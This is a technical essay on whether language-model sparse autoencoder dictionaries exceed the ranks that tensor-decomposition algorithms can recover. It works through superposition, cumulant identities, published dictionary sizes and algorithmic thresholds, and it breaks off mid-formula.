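# Comparing the Size of Language-Model Sparse Autoencoders with the Rank Limits of Tensor Decomposition

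## Features, dictionaries and moment tensors

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short sum of directions taken from a long list, called the dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction matches one thing the model represents, such as a city, a tone of voice or a bug in a piece of code. Tensor decomposition also recovers hidden directions, but from averages of products of measured quantities. It is an older subject, and *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) traces its use on hidden-variable problems back to the psychometrics of the 1940s. Its theorems come with limits because the known fast methods can find only a certain number of directions in a space of a given dimension. Sparse autoencoders now have dictionaries of up to 34 million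 directions in spaces of a few thousand dimensions, which raises the question of whether they exceed those limits.

### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it carries a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer, and d is the stream's width. Each layer computes an update in two steps and adds it to the vector. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore describes the vector at a given layer as holding everything the model has computed about the current token up to that point.

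How does a list of numbers hold a meaning? The usual working answer is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write it down as follows. A feature is a function of the input text, for example whether the text is a question, or whether it is about dogs. Feature i has a value x_i on the text and a fixed direction a_i in the residual stream, and the activation vector y is the weighted sum

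y = x_1 a_1 + x_2 a_2 + … + x_m a_m.

Most of the x_i are zero on any one token, because a given piece of text covers very few of the possible subjects.

In this formula, m can exceed d. A d-dimensional space can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a great many nearly perpendicular ones. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have an inner product of magnitude around 1/√d, which is about 0.016 at a width of 4,096. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which makes the dictionary overcomplete.

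When feature directions overlap, a readout along one direction also picks up a little of the other active features that overlap it, which the field calls interference. Garg and colleagues proved that interference is modest when few features are active together. If at most s of the m features are active, a width of order s² log m is enough for one fixed linear map to recover every feature value to a set accuracy. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the width, so it is not surprising that the residual stream can store millions of directions. The limits in tensor decomposition are far lower, growing only as powers of d, and they concern an outsider's ability to find the directions.

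Three features represented in a plane show how interference works. Their directions are unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, so every pair has inner product −1/2, and their values are zero or positive. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through this arrangement. When only feature 1 is active, with value t, the inner products of y with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one, so two dimensions can represent three features without error when only one is active at a time. When all three are active at the same strength, however, the vectors cancel and y is zero, so no decoder can distinguish this from a token with no active features. Sparsity makes such collisions rare, but they can still occur.

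All of this remains a hypothesis about real models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed the idea in small artificial networks, as proxies for something its authors "suspect might exist in real neural networks". The paper treats its geometric results as much less certain to carry over than superposition itself.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Suppose the hypothesis is right. An observer can record as many vectors y as desired, but sees neither the directions a_i nor the values x_i. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn both from the recordings. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. Their autoencoder has one hidden layer of m units, or latents. The encoder computes an activation for each latent,

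f_i(y) = ReLU(w_i · y + b_i),

and the decoder rebuilds the vector from those activations,

ŷ = c + f_1(y) v_1 + … + f_m(y) v_m.

Training adjusts the encoder weights w_i, the decoder directions v_i and the offsets b_i and c to make the following loss small on average over tokens:

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ f_i(y) ‖v_i‖.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, which pushes most of them to exactly zero on most tokens. The penalty includes the length ‖v_i‖ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every latent's activation and lengthening its decoder direction in proportion. In the trained autoencoders, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance of the language model's activations.

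A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the loss measures only how well the estimates reconstruct y. Shi and colleagues distinguish between the claim that some decoder can recover a feature's value from the activations and the claim that a method has recovered the direction a_i itself from samples, up to relabelling, sign and scale. They call the second identification, and point out that accurate reconstruction does not establish it, since different dictionaries can explain the same data. They also report an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. This is a good reason to want a method of finding the directions that does not rely on the autoencoder's loss.

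### Moments and cumulants

The classical route starts from moment tensors. The moment tensor of order k is the array of averages of all products of k coordinates of y. At order one it is the mean, a list of d numbers, and at order two it is a d × d matrix. At order three it is a d × d × d cube whose entry in position (α, β, γ) is E[y_α y_β y_γ], where E is the average over tokens. The notation a⊗a⊗a means the cube with entries a_α a_β a_γ, so the third moment is E[y⊗y⊗y].

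A cumulant tensor is a moment tensor minus the part that lower orders explain. At order two this is the covariance matrix, and at order three it is the third moment about the mean. From order four, the correction involves more than subtracting the mean. Cumulants are well suited here because they add over independent contributions and because every cumulant above the second is zero for a Gaussian (bell-curve) variable.

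Now take y = Σ x_i a_i and assume that the values x_i are independent of one another. Subtract the means, so that every x_i averages to zero, and multiply out the third moment:

E[y⊗y⊗y] = Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k E[x_i x_j x_k] a_i⊗a_j⊗a_k.

Consider a term in which one index occurs only once, say i = 5 with j and k both different from 5. Independence lets x_5 come out of the average as a separate factor, E[x_5], and that factor is zero. With three indices, every term has such a lone index unless all three are equal. The triple sum collapses to a single one:

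κ3(y) = Σ κ3(x_i) a_i⊗a_i⊗a_i,

where κ3(x_i) = E[x_i³] is the third cumulant of the centred value x_i, a single number that measures how lopsided its distribution is.

At order four some unwanted terms survive, because four indices can form two equal pairs. The pair i, i, k, k leaves E[x_i²] E[x_k²], which is not zero. The fourth cumulant removes exactly these terms by subtracting products of second moments, one for each of the three ways to split four positions into two pairs. What is left has the same form as before:

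κ4(y) = Σ κ4(x_i) a_i⊗a_i⊗a_i⊗a_i, with κ4(x_i) = E[x_i⁴] − 3 E[x_i²]².

Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, state the identity for every order and any number of directions. Independent component analysis is the problem of unmixing independent signals, such as several voices in one recording. Independent Gaussian noise is not a problem in principle, because its fourth cumulant is zero. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) gives the fourth-order theorem for y plus such noise.

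For a feature that is on (value 1) with frequency p and off (value 0) otherwise, κ3 = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) and κ4 = p(1 − p)(1 − 6p + 6p²). Both are close to p when p is small. Every rare feature therefore contributes to both tensors, but with a small weight, about 0.00001 for a feature active on one token in 100,000. The assumption that features are independent is strong, and features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for San Francisco plainly violate it.

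### Why second moments are not enough

The covariance matrix is far cheaper to estimate than a cube of third moments, so it would be convenient if the directions could be read off from it. The three vectors at 120 degrees show why this fails. In coordinates they are (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). If the three features are independent with variance 1, the covariance of y is the sum of the matrices a_i a_iᵀ, and adding up the entries gives

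a_1 a_1ᵀ + a_2 a_2ᵀ + a_3 a_3ᵀ = (3/2) I,

where I is the identity matrix. Turn the three vectors through any angle, as a rigid group, and the sum is still (3/2) I. An observer with perfect knowledge of the covariance has learned nothing about where the vectors point.

The third order behaves differently. Let u be the unit vector at angle θ from a_1, and add up the cubes of its inner products with the three directions. Each inner product is the cosine of an angle, and cos³φ equals (3 cos φ + cos 3φ)/4. The three cos φ terms cancel because the vectors sum to zero. The three cos 3φ terms coincide, because a shift of 120 degrees becomes a full turn once tripled. Hence

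Σ ⟨a_i, u⟩³ = (3/4) cos 3θ,

which peaks at θ = 0, 120 and 240 degrees, precisely at the three directions. Rotate the vectors and the peaks rotate with them. In terms of data, the observer projects the activations onto a line, measures the skew of the result, and looks for the lines where the skew is largest. Golovaty, Kurzke and colleagues (2022), in *Tetrahedral frame fields via constrained third order symmetric tensors*, use the same tensor in work motivated by liquid crystals. They prove that it fixes the orientation of such a three-pronged frame up to a turn of 120 degrees, which only relabels the prongs.

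A higher-order moment is not always more informative. For this trio, the sum of fourth powers, Σ ⟨a_i, u⟩⁴, equals 9/8 for every u, so the fourth moment is as uninformative as the second.

The failure at order two is general, not specific to the plane. Let A be the d × m matrix whose columns are the directions, each scaled by the standard deviation of its feature. The covariance is AAᵀ. For any m × m rotation matrix O, replacing A with AO changes the columns but not the covariance, since OOᵀ = I. Vijayaraghavan (2020), in *Efficient Tensor Decomposition*, calls this the rotation problem and notes that it is a familiar problem in factor analysis, where the second moment determines the factors only up to a rotation.

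### Rank, and three separate questions

A tensor of the form a⊗a⊗a has rank one. The rank of a general tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it. For a d×d matrix, this is the ordinary rank, which cannot exceed d. A d×d×d tensor can have a much larger rank, which makes overcomplete dictionaries possible. UC Davis' *Recent Advances in Tensor Decomposition* gives a simple upper bound of d². By the cumulant identity, κ3(y) is a sum of m rank-one terms, one per feature. If this is the only way to write it with so few terms, decomposing the tensor recovers the features.

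The "if" covers a good deal, and discussions of tensor methods go wrong when they mix up the three things that have to hold.

Third moments do not always determine the directions uniquely. In the plane example, the cubic has four coefficients, but three directions with three unknown weights make six unknowns, so a whole family of other trios with unequal weights produces the same cubic. The peaks identified the right directions only because the features had equal weights and the vectors had unit length. In higher dimensions, a symmetric cube of side d holds about d³/6 separate numbers and there are roughly m·d unknowns, so the count allows m of order d². UC Davis reports that uniqueness does hold for m up to a constant times d² for generic directions, meaning all choices outside a set of measure zero. The full distribution of the data can determine directions that third moments alone do not.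 Wang and Seigal recall a theorem that the distribution of y determines the directions, however many there are, whenever none of the independent values is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line. With two Gaussian values it does not, because rotating those two leaves the distribution unchanged.

When the directions are linearly independent, which requires m ≤ d, a classical method called Jennrich's algorithm finds the decomposition quickly. Choose two random vectors u and v, and use the entries of each as weights to sum the slices of the cube into a matrix. Both matrices have the form A D Aᵀ, with the same directions in A and different diagonal matrices D. If m = d, multiplying the first matrix by the inverse of the second gives A D' A⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the directions. The method fails when m exceeds d, because a d × d matrix has at most d independent eigenvectors. Decomposition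 is NP-hard in the worst case, so nobody expects an efficient method that works for every tensor. For generic overcomplete directions, the algorithms that UC Davis lists work only up to a small multiple of d, far below the d² at which uniqueness is known. For random directions, which are easier, *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for third-order tensors that handles nearly d^{3/2} directions.

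The identity concerns exact averages, but an observer has only finitely many tokens from which to estimate the tensor. Vijayaraghavan notes that estimating a single average to accuracy ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, and that estimating an entire moment tensor takes a number of samples that grows as a power of the dimension, with an exponent that rises with the tensor's order. An algorithm that works on the exact tensor is of little use if it fails on an estimated one. When Vijayaraghavan wrote, many uniqueness results had no known version that tolerates estimation error.

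### The comparison

We express the dictionary size m of a real sparse autoencoder as a power of its width d, and compare that power with the powers at which efficient recovery from moments stops working. For random directions, these are about d^{3/2} with third moments and about d² with fourth moments.

The result affects whether a user can check that a dictionary is correct. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives one precise sense in which a dictionary can be the right one. Suppose the activations are exact sums over some dictionary with at most s features active, and the inputs include every combination of features. Then any other dictionary that trades size efficiently against description length needs at least 2s features on some input. This property would single out the right dictionary, but somebody still has to find and recognise it. If m is below the threshold and the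 features behave like independent values on random directions, a fast algorithm could in principle compute the directions from third or fourth moments alone, and the user could compare them with the autoencoder's. Agreement would be real evidence because the two methods work so differently. If m is above the threshold, no known fast method of this kind can provide that check. The dictionary could still be correct, since a sparse autoencoder trains on whole activation vectors and never computes the averages to which the thresholds apply.

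## Choosing the feature count and the dimension

Comparing a dictionary with a threshold requires choosing a feature count m and a dimension d. Errors in d matter more, because doubling d multiplies d^{3/2} by about 2.8 and d² by four, while doubling m only doubles its ratio to any threshold. The largest dictionaries come from companies that do not publish d.

### Published dictionaries

With 33,554,432 latents, the largest of Templeton and colleagues' three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries still seems to be the largest published. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

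Publicly available dictionaries are smaller. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) for its Gemma 2 models and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Gemma 3. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B, and *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a separate dictionary for the same model from the interpretability company Goodfire. The newest large suite, the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), covers seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the main open suites in June 2026, and none of the four earlier suites on its list had a dictionary of much more than a million latents.

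| Language model | Width d | Latents m | Active per token | Training tokens | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | unpublished | 1,048,576 | under 300 | — | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | unpublished | 4,194,304 | under 300 | — | 35% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | unpublished | 33,554,432 | under 300 | — | 65% |
| GPT-4 | unpublished | 16 million | — | 40 billion | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | about 2,300 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | 38 and 76 (two examples) | 4 to 16 billion | — |
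| Gemma 2 9B | about 3,580 | 16,384 to 1,048,576 | — | 4 to 16 billion | — |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | — | 16K to 1M | 10 to 150 (targets) | — | — |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Llama Scope) | 4,096 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 | — | about 10% (guideline) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Goodfire) | 4,096 | 65,536 | — | — | — |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 | — | negligible |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 | — | negligible |
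| Qwen3.5-27B | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 | — | negligible |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 2,048 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 50 and 100 | — | negligible |

Dashes mark missing figures. The Gemma 2 widths are calculated from He and colleagues' ratios of latents to width, which are 28.5 for 65,536 latents on the smaller model and 36.6 for 131,072 on the larger. Lieberum and colleagues released several dictionaries of each size with different numbers of active latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the averages of 38 and 76 active latents, measured on two dictionaries with 16,384 latents. McDougall and colleagues offer residual-stream dictionaries in the same range of sizes for every Gemma 3 model. Smaller models have narrower residual streams, so m is largest relative to d on the smallest model.

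A moment tensor describes the activations at one position in one model, so m has to be the count for that position rather than the total for a release. The main Gemma Scope release has more than 30 million latents, close to the Sonnet figure, but they are spread across more than 400 separate autoencoders at different layers and sites. Llama Scope has about 21 million latents in total, with two dictionaries at each of 128 positions and at most 131,072 latents in any one dictionary.

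### Unpublished widths

Anthropic withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. Users of an online forum have variously guessed that its width is about 8,200, about 12,000 or at most 30,000.

All three guesses for Sonnet's width are based on the size or shape of other models, not on evidence about Sonnet itself. A standard transformer has roughly 12 × (number of layers) × d² parameters, where d is the width. By this formula, GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of about 12,000, has close to 175 billion. The guess of 12,000 comes from assuming that Sonnet has the same shape as GPT-3, and the guess of 8,200 from assuming that it is closer to Llama 70B. The guess of 30,000 is meant as a ceiling, since a model with a trillion parameters in 96 layers would have a width of about 29,500. The trillion comes from a prediction market on the size of Claude 3 Opus, the larger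 model in the same family.

Increasing the assumed width d from 8,200 to 30,000 raises d² from 67 million to 900 million and lowers the implied exponent of the largest Sonnet dictionary, log m divided by log d, from 1.92 to 1.68. Any statement about Sonnet must therefore hold across the whole range or specify the assumed width. There is even less evidence about GPT-4's width, so the same range can serve only as a placeholder.

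### Trained latents and live latents

The number of trained latents is the easiest value of m to look up, but researchers choose it, usually to fit a computing budget or to be a round multiple of the width. The Qwen Team, for instance, used 16 times the width on every model without a mixture-of-experts design. Training does not prevent a dictionary from having more latents than the model has features. In the extreme case that Gao and colleagues describe, an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly by spreading latents densely through the space, without finding any structure.

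Many trained latents also never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues used the same test. By this test, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in the largest Sonnet dictionary are live, as are about 2.7 million in the 4-million-latent dictionary. The GPT-4 dictionary has half as many trained latents as the largest Sonnet dictionary but more live ones, about 15 million.

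That reversal probably comes more from training technique than from differences between the two language models. Gao and colleagues initialized each encoder as the transpose of its decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. Without such measures, up to 90 percent of latents died.

For a comparison with moment tensors, it is better to count live latents than all trained latents, because a latent that never fires adds nothing to the tensor. But whether a latent counts as dead depends on the sample size. A latent that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90 percent chance of not firing in a 10-million-token sample, and would then count as dead. He et al. used a much shorter sample of 100,000 tokens and considered about 10 percent inactive satisfactory. They note that the inactive latents include very rare features as well as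 training failures. The shares of dead latents in the table are therefore not all directly comparable.

Even so, correcting the feature count from 34 million to 12 million lowers the implied exponent only from 1.92 to 1.81 at a width of 8,200. This change is smaller than the uncertainty from the unknown width.

### Merging near-duplicates

Two live latents can point in almost the same direction, and counting both then seems wrong. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of the latents in their release likely overlap. The number left after merging depends on what counts as a duplicate.

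Removing duplicate latents under a strict test hardly changes the feature count. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, looked for latents in Gemma Scope dictionaries that lie almost on the same line as their nearest neighbour, and found between 10 and 100 in some dictionaries. In a dictionary of 262,144 latents, the neighbour of every such latent was dead over more than 250 million tokens, so removing dead latents had already removed the duplicates.

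A looser test could remove many latents. The smallest Sonnet dictionary has one latent for San Francisco. The 4-million-latent dictionary has two in its place, and the largest has eleven. These are close to the original in direction but respond to more specific things, a pattern called feature splitting. If every latent in the smallest dictionary had split into eleven, merging each group back into one would cut the largest dictionary's 12 million live latents to about one million, roughly the size of the smallest dictionary.

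Merging on that scale would probably be wrong. "Scaling Monosemanticity" also reports earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries that have no close counterpart in the smallest. "Llama Scope" reports a latent for Brexit in its larger Llama dictionary, where the closest match in the smaller one responds to historical movements in general. A model that distinguishes Brexit from other historical movements might well have a separate feature for it. "Llama Scope" adds that there is no principled cutoff for when two directions are close enough to count as neighbours. A merged count should therefore be given with its cutoff, and one million is best read as a low estimate for the largest Sonnet dictionary.

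### Features that the dictionaries miss

The theory is about the number of features in the language model, which nobody knows. All the counts so far are of features in an autoencoder.

There is good evidence that the Sonnet dictionaries miss features. Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

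They then studied which concepts get a latent. They chose 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods per category, each of which a single unambiguous word can express. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a prompt containing it, took the five most active latents on the last token, and had Sonnet write an explanation of what each latent responds to. A human rater decided whether any explanation singled out the concept. They also estimated how often each word occurs in text similar to the autoencoder's training data.

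Common concepts nearly always had a latent, and rare ones mostly did not. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

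We would expect this pattern if autoencoders learn concepts in order of frequency and concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/n. The rarest concept in a dictionary that learns the m most common ones then has a frequency proportional to 1/m. Templeton and colleagues offer this explanation as speculation. If it is right, the pattern has no natural end, because text always contains rarer concepts, and the curve cannot be used to estimate how many features the model itself has.

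There are two further reasons not to read a feature count off the curve. The autoencoders' training text closely resembled Sonnet's training text, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a latent is missing because of what Sonnet learned or because the autoencoder saw the concept too rarely. A concept also does not need its own feature. The researchers give the example of New York City, which a model could specify by activating "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together. Combining features this way could let a model represent far more concepts than it has features.

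Templeton and colleagues nevertheless think it quite likely that they found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even at the single layer they studied. They don't estimate the total, and they question whether "all the features" is the right way to think about it. Two orders of magnitude above 12 million would be 1.2 billion, which is more than d² even for a width d of 30,000.

Participants in the forum discussion of Sonnet's width also guessed at the total number of features. One suggested about 67 million, on the theory that the number of things a model can know is proportional to the square of its width. That figure is 8,200 squared, so comparing it with d² would be circular. Another assumed that a model with 70 billion parameters stores six billion bits of memorised information, which gives 500 million features at 12 bits each. The storage results do not narrow these estimates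 much, since Garg and colleagues' bound allows the number of features to grow exponentially with the width.

### Curved features

Every count so far treats a feature as one direction with one value, but some features may need more than one direction. For example, a model could represent the hour of the day as a point on a circle, so that 11 p.m. lies next to midnight. Such a feature is called a feature manifold, and an autoencoder can use many latents to represent one.

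Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with small autoencoders trained on points from a circle. Each latent learned to fire on one arc, and together the arcs tiled the circle. In runs with 4, 8 and 24 latents, those with more latents had shorter arcs and a slightly lower loss. Dozens of latents could be added before the loss stopped improving.

How far this goes in a large dictionary depends on how training divides a fixed number of latents, N, among the features. In the model that Michaud and colleagues analyse, feature i is active with frequency p_i, and L_i(n_i) is the loss on that feature when n_i latents serve it. Training then minimises

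p_1 L_1(n_1) + p_2 L_2(n_2) + …, with n_1 + n_2 + … = N.

If a feature is simply on or off, one latent captures it and a second adds nothing. If all features are like this, N latents cover the N most common features, and m counts features correctly. For a curved feature, suppose the loss falls as n^{−β}, where n is the number of latents used for that feature. Each extra latent then still helps a little, and adding one to a very common curved feature can reduce the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature.

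In one simulation, the most common feature was curved and all the others were on or off, with frequencies proportional to i^{−1.5}. An autoencoder with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents tiled the curved feature. A short calculation gives nearly the same split for β = 0.05. On a scale where the most common feature has frequency 1, the last tile lowers the loss by about β n^{−(1+β)}, which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ when n is 97 million. The three-millionth feature also has a frequency of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so another tile and another feature would lower the loss by about the same amount.

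When all the features are curved and their frequencies fall as i^{−(1+α)}, the number of discovered features stays proportional to N if β is larger than α. If β is smaller, the number grows only as N^{(1+β)/(1+α)}, so the ratio of discovered features to latents shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows.

Nobody has measured either exponent well for a real language model. For β, Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on hollow spheres and found a value of about 0.05 in six to eight dimensions, with room for at least 10,000 latents. For α, they suggest borrowing the exponents that describe how a language model's loss falls as the model grows, which earlier work put at 0.07 and 0.34, though they call this approach highly speculative. Both values exceed 0.05, so tiling would dominate if these values hold.

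Michaud and colleagues also looked at how often latents fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Ranked from most to least common, the frequencies fall with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope should be −(1 + α), which would make α negative and put the dictionaries on the harmless side. The firing rates of latents also may not match those of the underlying features.

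Another experiment by Michaud and colleagues gives the best reason to doubt that tiling dominates. Every point on a hollow sphere has the same intensity, whereas a real feature is sometimes strongly active and sometimes weakly active. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Under those conditions, a circular feature would take about four latents, and m would overstate the number of features only slightly. Michaud and colleagues regard this as probably the strongest argument that real autoencoders don't have the tiling problem, but they leave the question open.

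The shortage of near-duplicates in Gemma Scope supports the same conclusion, but only for simple shapes. Twenty-four evenly spaced tiles on a circle are 15 degrees apart, close enough to stand out as near-duplicates. But on a sphere in eight dimensions, 10,000 tiles can all be at least 20 degrees apart, so a search for nearly parallel latents could miss them.

If tiling does happen, the dictionary size is the wrong number to compare with a tensor's rank. A curved feature that is confined to a plane and independent of the other features contributes a 2 × 2 × 2 block to the third cumulant. By the d² bound on the rank of a cube, this block has rank at most four, however many latents the autoencoder uses to cover the feature. The dictionary size could therefore exceed a rank threshold while the tensor's rank is well below it. The dictionary size could also understate the rank, because the rare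 features that an autoencoder leaves out to make room for tiles are still in the activations and add to the tensor.

### Effective dimension

The width d may overstate the relevant dimension, because activations may not use all of it. If every activation lay in a k-dimensional subspace, the moment tensor would, after a rotation of the coordinates, be a k × k × k cube surrounded by zeros. The relevant thresholds would then be k^{3/2} and k², however wide the residual stream was.

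Real activations are unlikely to fit a subspace exactly, so researchers measure how unevenly the variance is spread. One method, which *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses, is to count how many principal components (perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance) are needed to explain a set share of the total, such as 98 percent. Another is the participation ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines it from the variances λ_i along the principal components:

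PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i².

It equals d if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all the variance lies in a single direction.

The two measures can differ widely. If one direction in a space of width 4,096 has variance 4,095 and each of the others has variance 1, the participation ratio is about 4, but explaining 98 percent of the variance takes more than 3,900 components. This example is artificial, but language models do produce a few extremely large activations. The Qwen Team filtered out activations with very large norms before training, and found them most often at the first token of a sequence in two of the Qwen3 models. Including such tokens could make the participation ratio very low even if the features occupy many directions.

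Uneven variance does not lower the thresholds by itself, either. Stretching the weak directions until all have equal variance is an invertible change of coordinates, which preserves tensor rank. With exact moments, the example above would therefore still have 4,096 usable dimensions. But when the moments are estimated from data, stretching a weak direction also magnifies its noise. A direction becomes unusable when its signal is too small to estimate, so the effective dimension depends partly on how many tokens the observer has.

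Published measurements of language models do not yet give a number to use in place of d. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), three components usually explained over 90 percent of the variance, but the models were toy transformers trained on a simple artificial process. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that participation ratios did not rise with model width across 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. This would be important if it held for the whole residual stream, but the measurements cover only two subspaces constructed from the responses to particular sets of prompts.

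*Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of measure matters. From early to late layers, the effective rank of the activations as a whole rose, but the local intrinsic dimension, estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, fell in most of the models.

The comparison with tensor thresholds should use the full dimension d rather than the local dimension. If only s features are active on a token, small changes in their values can move the activation in at most s directions, so the local dimension is at most s. Across many tokens, different sets of active features can still span all d dimensions. A low local dimension is therefore expected when features are sparse, and is no reason to lower d.

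That leaves the nominal width as the practical choice. It is the largest value that d can take, so it gives the tensor methods their highest thresholds, and a dictionary that exceeds a threshold at the nominal width would exceed it by more at any smaller dimension. A dictionary just below a threshold at the nominal width could exceed it at a smaller dimension. Llama Scope's larger dictionary has an implied exponent of 1.42 at a width of 4,096, but with half as many usable dimensions the exponent would be 1.55, which is above 3/2.

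## Choosing the threshold: moment order, constants and logarithms

At a width of 4,096, d^{3/2} is 262,144 and d² is about 16.8 million. Both are approximate limits, because the theorems behind them hold as d grows without bound and omit constants and powers of log d that can change either limit by a factor of ten or more.

The thresholds also concern different things: how many directions an existing algorithm can provably find, whether a better algorithm might exist, and how many directions the moments determine at all.

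### Third moments: algorithms that reach d^{3/2}

The algorithm of Ma and colleagues assumes m directions drawn independently and uniformly from the unit sphere, and takes as input a tensor close to the sum of their cubes, Σ a_i⊗a_i⊗a_i. With high probability it returns a list in which every true direction has a close match and every entry is close to a true direction. The bound on the squared error combines a positive power of m/d^{3/2} with a term proportional to the error in the input tensor. The guarantee is therefore strong when m is well below d^{3/2} and weakens as m approaches it.

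Ma and colleagues get past m = d, the limit of Jennrich's algorithm on the third moment, by inferring a substitute for the sixth moment and running Jennrich's algorithm on that. The sixth moment is the sum of six-fold products of the a_i, and it can be treated as a third-order tensor built from the products a_i⊗a_i. These products have d² coordinates, and for random directions they are linearly independent, as Jennrich's algorithm requires, and nearly perpendicular, even when m is far above d. To infer the substitute, Ma and colleagues use a technique called sum-of-squares. They search for a set of higher moments that agrees with the known third moment and passes a large family of consistency checks, such as the requirement that the average of a squared polynomial is never negative. They prove that for random directions with m below d^{3/2}, up to logarithmic factors, the inferred moments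 are close enough to the true ones for Jennrich's algorithm to work.

Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition*, reached the same range with ordinary linear algebra, and their construction makes it easier to see where the exponent 3/2 comes from. Multiply two copies of the third-moment tensor together along one index and rearrange the result into a d² × d² matrix:

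Σ_i Σ_j ⟨a_i, a_j⟩ (a_i⊗a_j)(a_i⊗a_j)ᵀ.

The m terms with i = j are the signal, each with strength 1 along its own product a_i⊗a_i, and the roughly m² terms with i ≠ j are noise. Each noise term has a weight of about 1/√d, the typical inner product of two random directions, so the squared weights sum to about m²/d. If the noise spreads evenly over the matrix's d² dimensions, its strength in each is about √(m²/d³) = m/d^{3/2}. The signal can be distinguished from the noise only while m/d^{3/2} is well below 1. The bound that Ding and colleagues use has the same form, with extra logarithmic factors. An older spectral method had noise of about m^{3/2}/d², which reaches 1 at m = d^{4/3}, or 65,536 directions at a width of 4,096.

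Both theorems allow m up to d^{3/2} divided by an unspecified power of log d, so neither gives a numerical threshold. For d = 4,096, d^{3/2} is 262,144 and the natural logarithm of d is about 8.3. Dividing by one logarithmic factor lowers the limit to about 31,500, and dividing by two lowers it to about 3,800. The second limit is less than d, so the theorem would then guarantee nothing beyond what Jennrich's algorithm already provides. The algorithms may well do better than their proofs, since logarithmic factors often come from loose bounds. But the theorems alone do not establish that either algorithm works for, say, 200,000 directions at this width.

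### Evidence that d^{3/2} is a barrier

*Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gave the first evidence that a cleverer algorithm could not handle higher ranks, at least for random inputs. Earlier hardness proofs covered only the worst case.

Wein's problem differs slightly from the one that the algorithms solve. For an odd order k, the observer receives

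T = (1 + δ) a_1^{⊗k} + a_2^{⊗k} + … + a_m^{⊗k},

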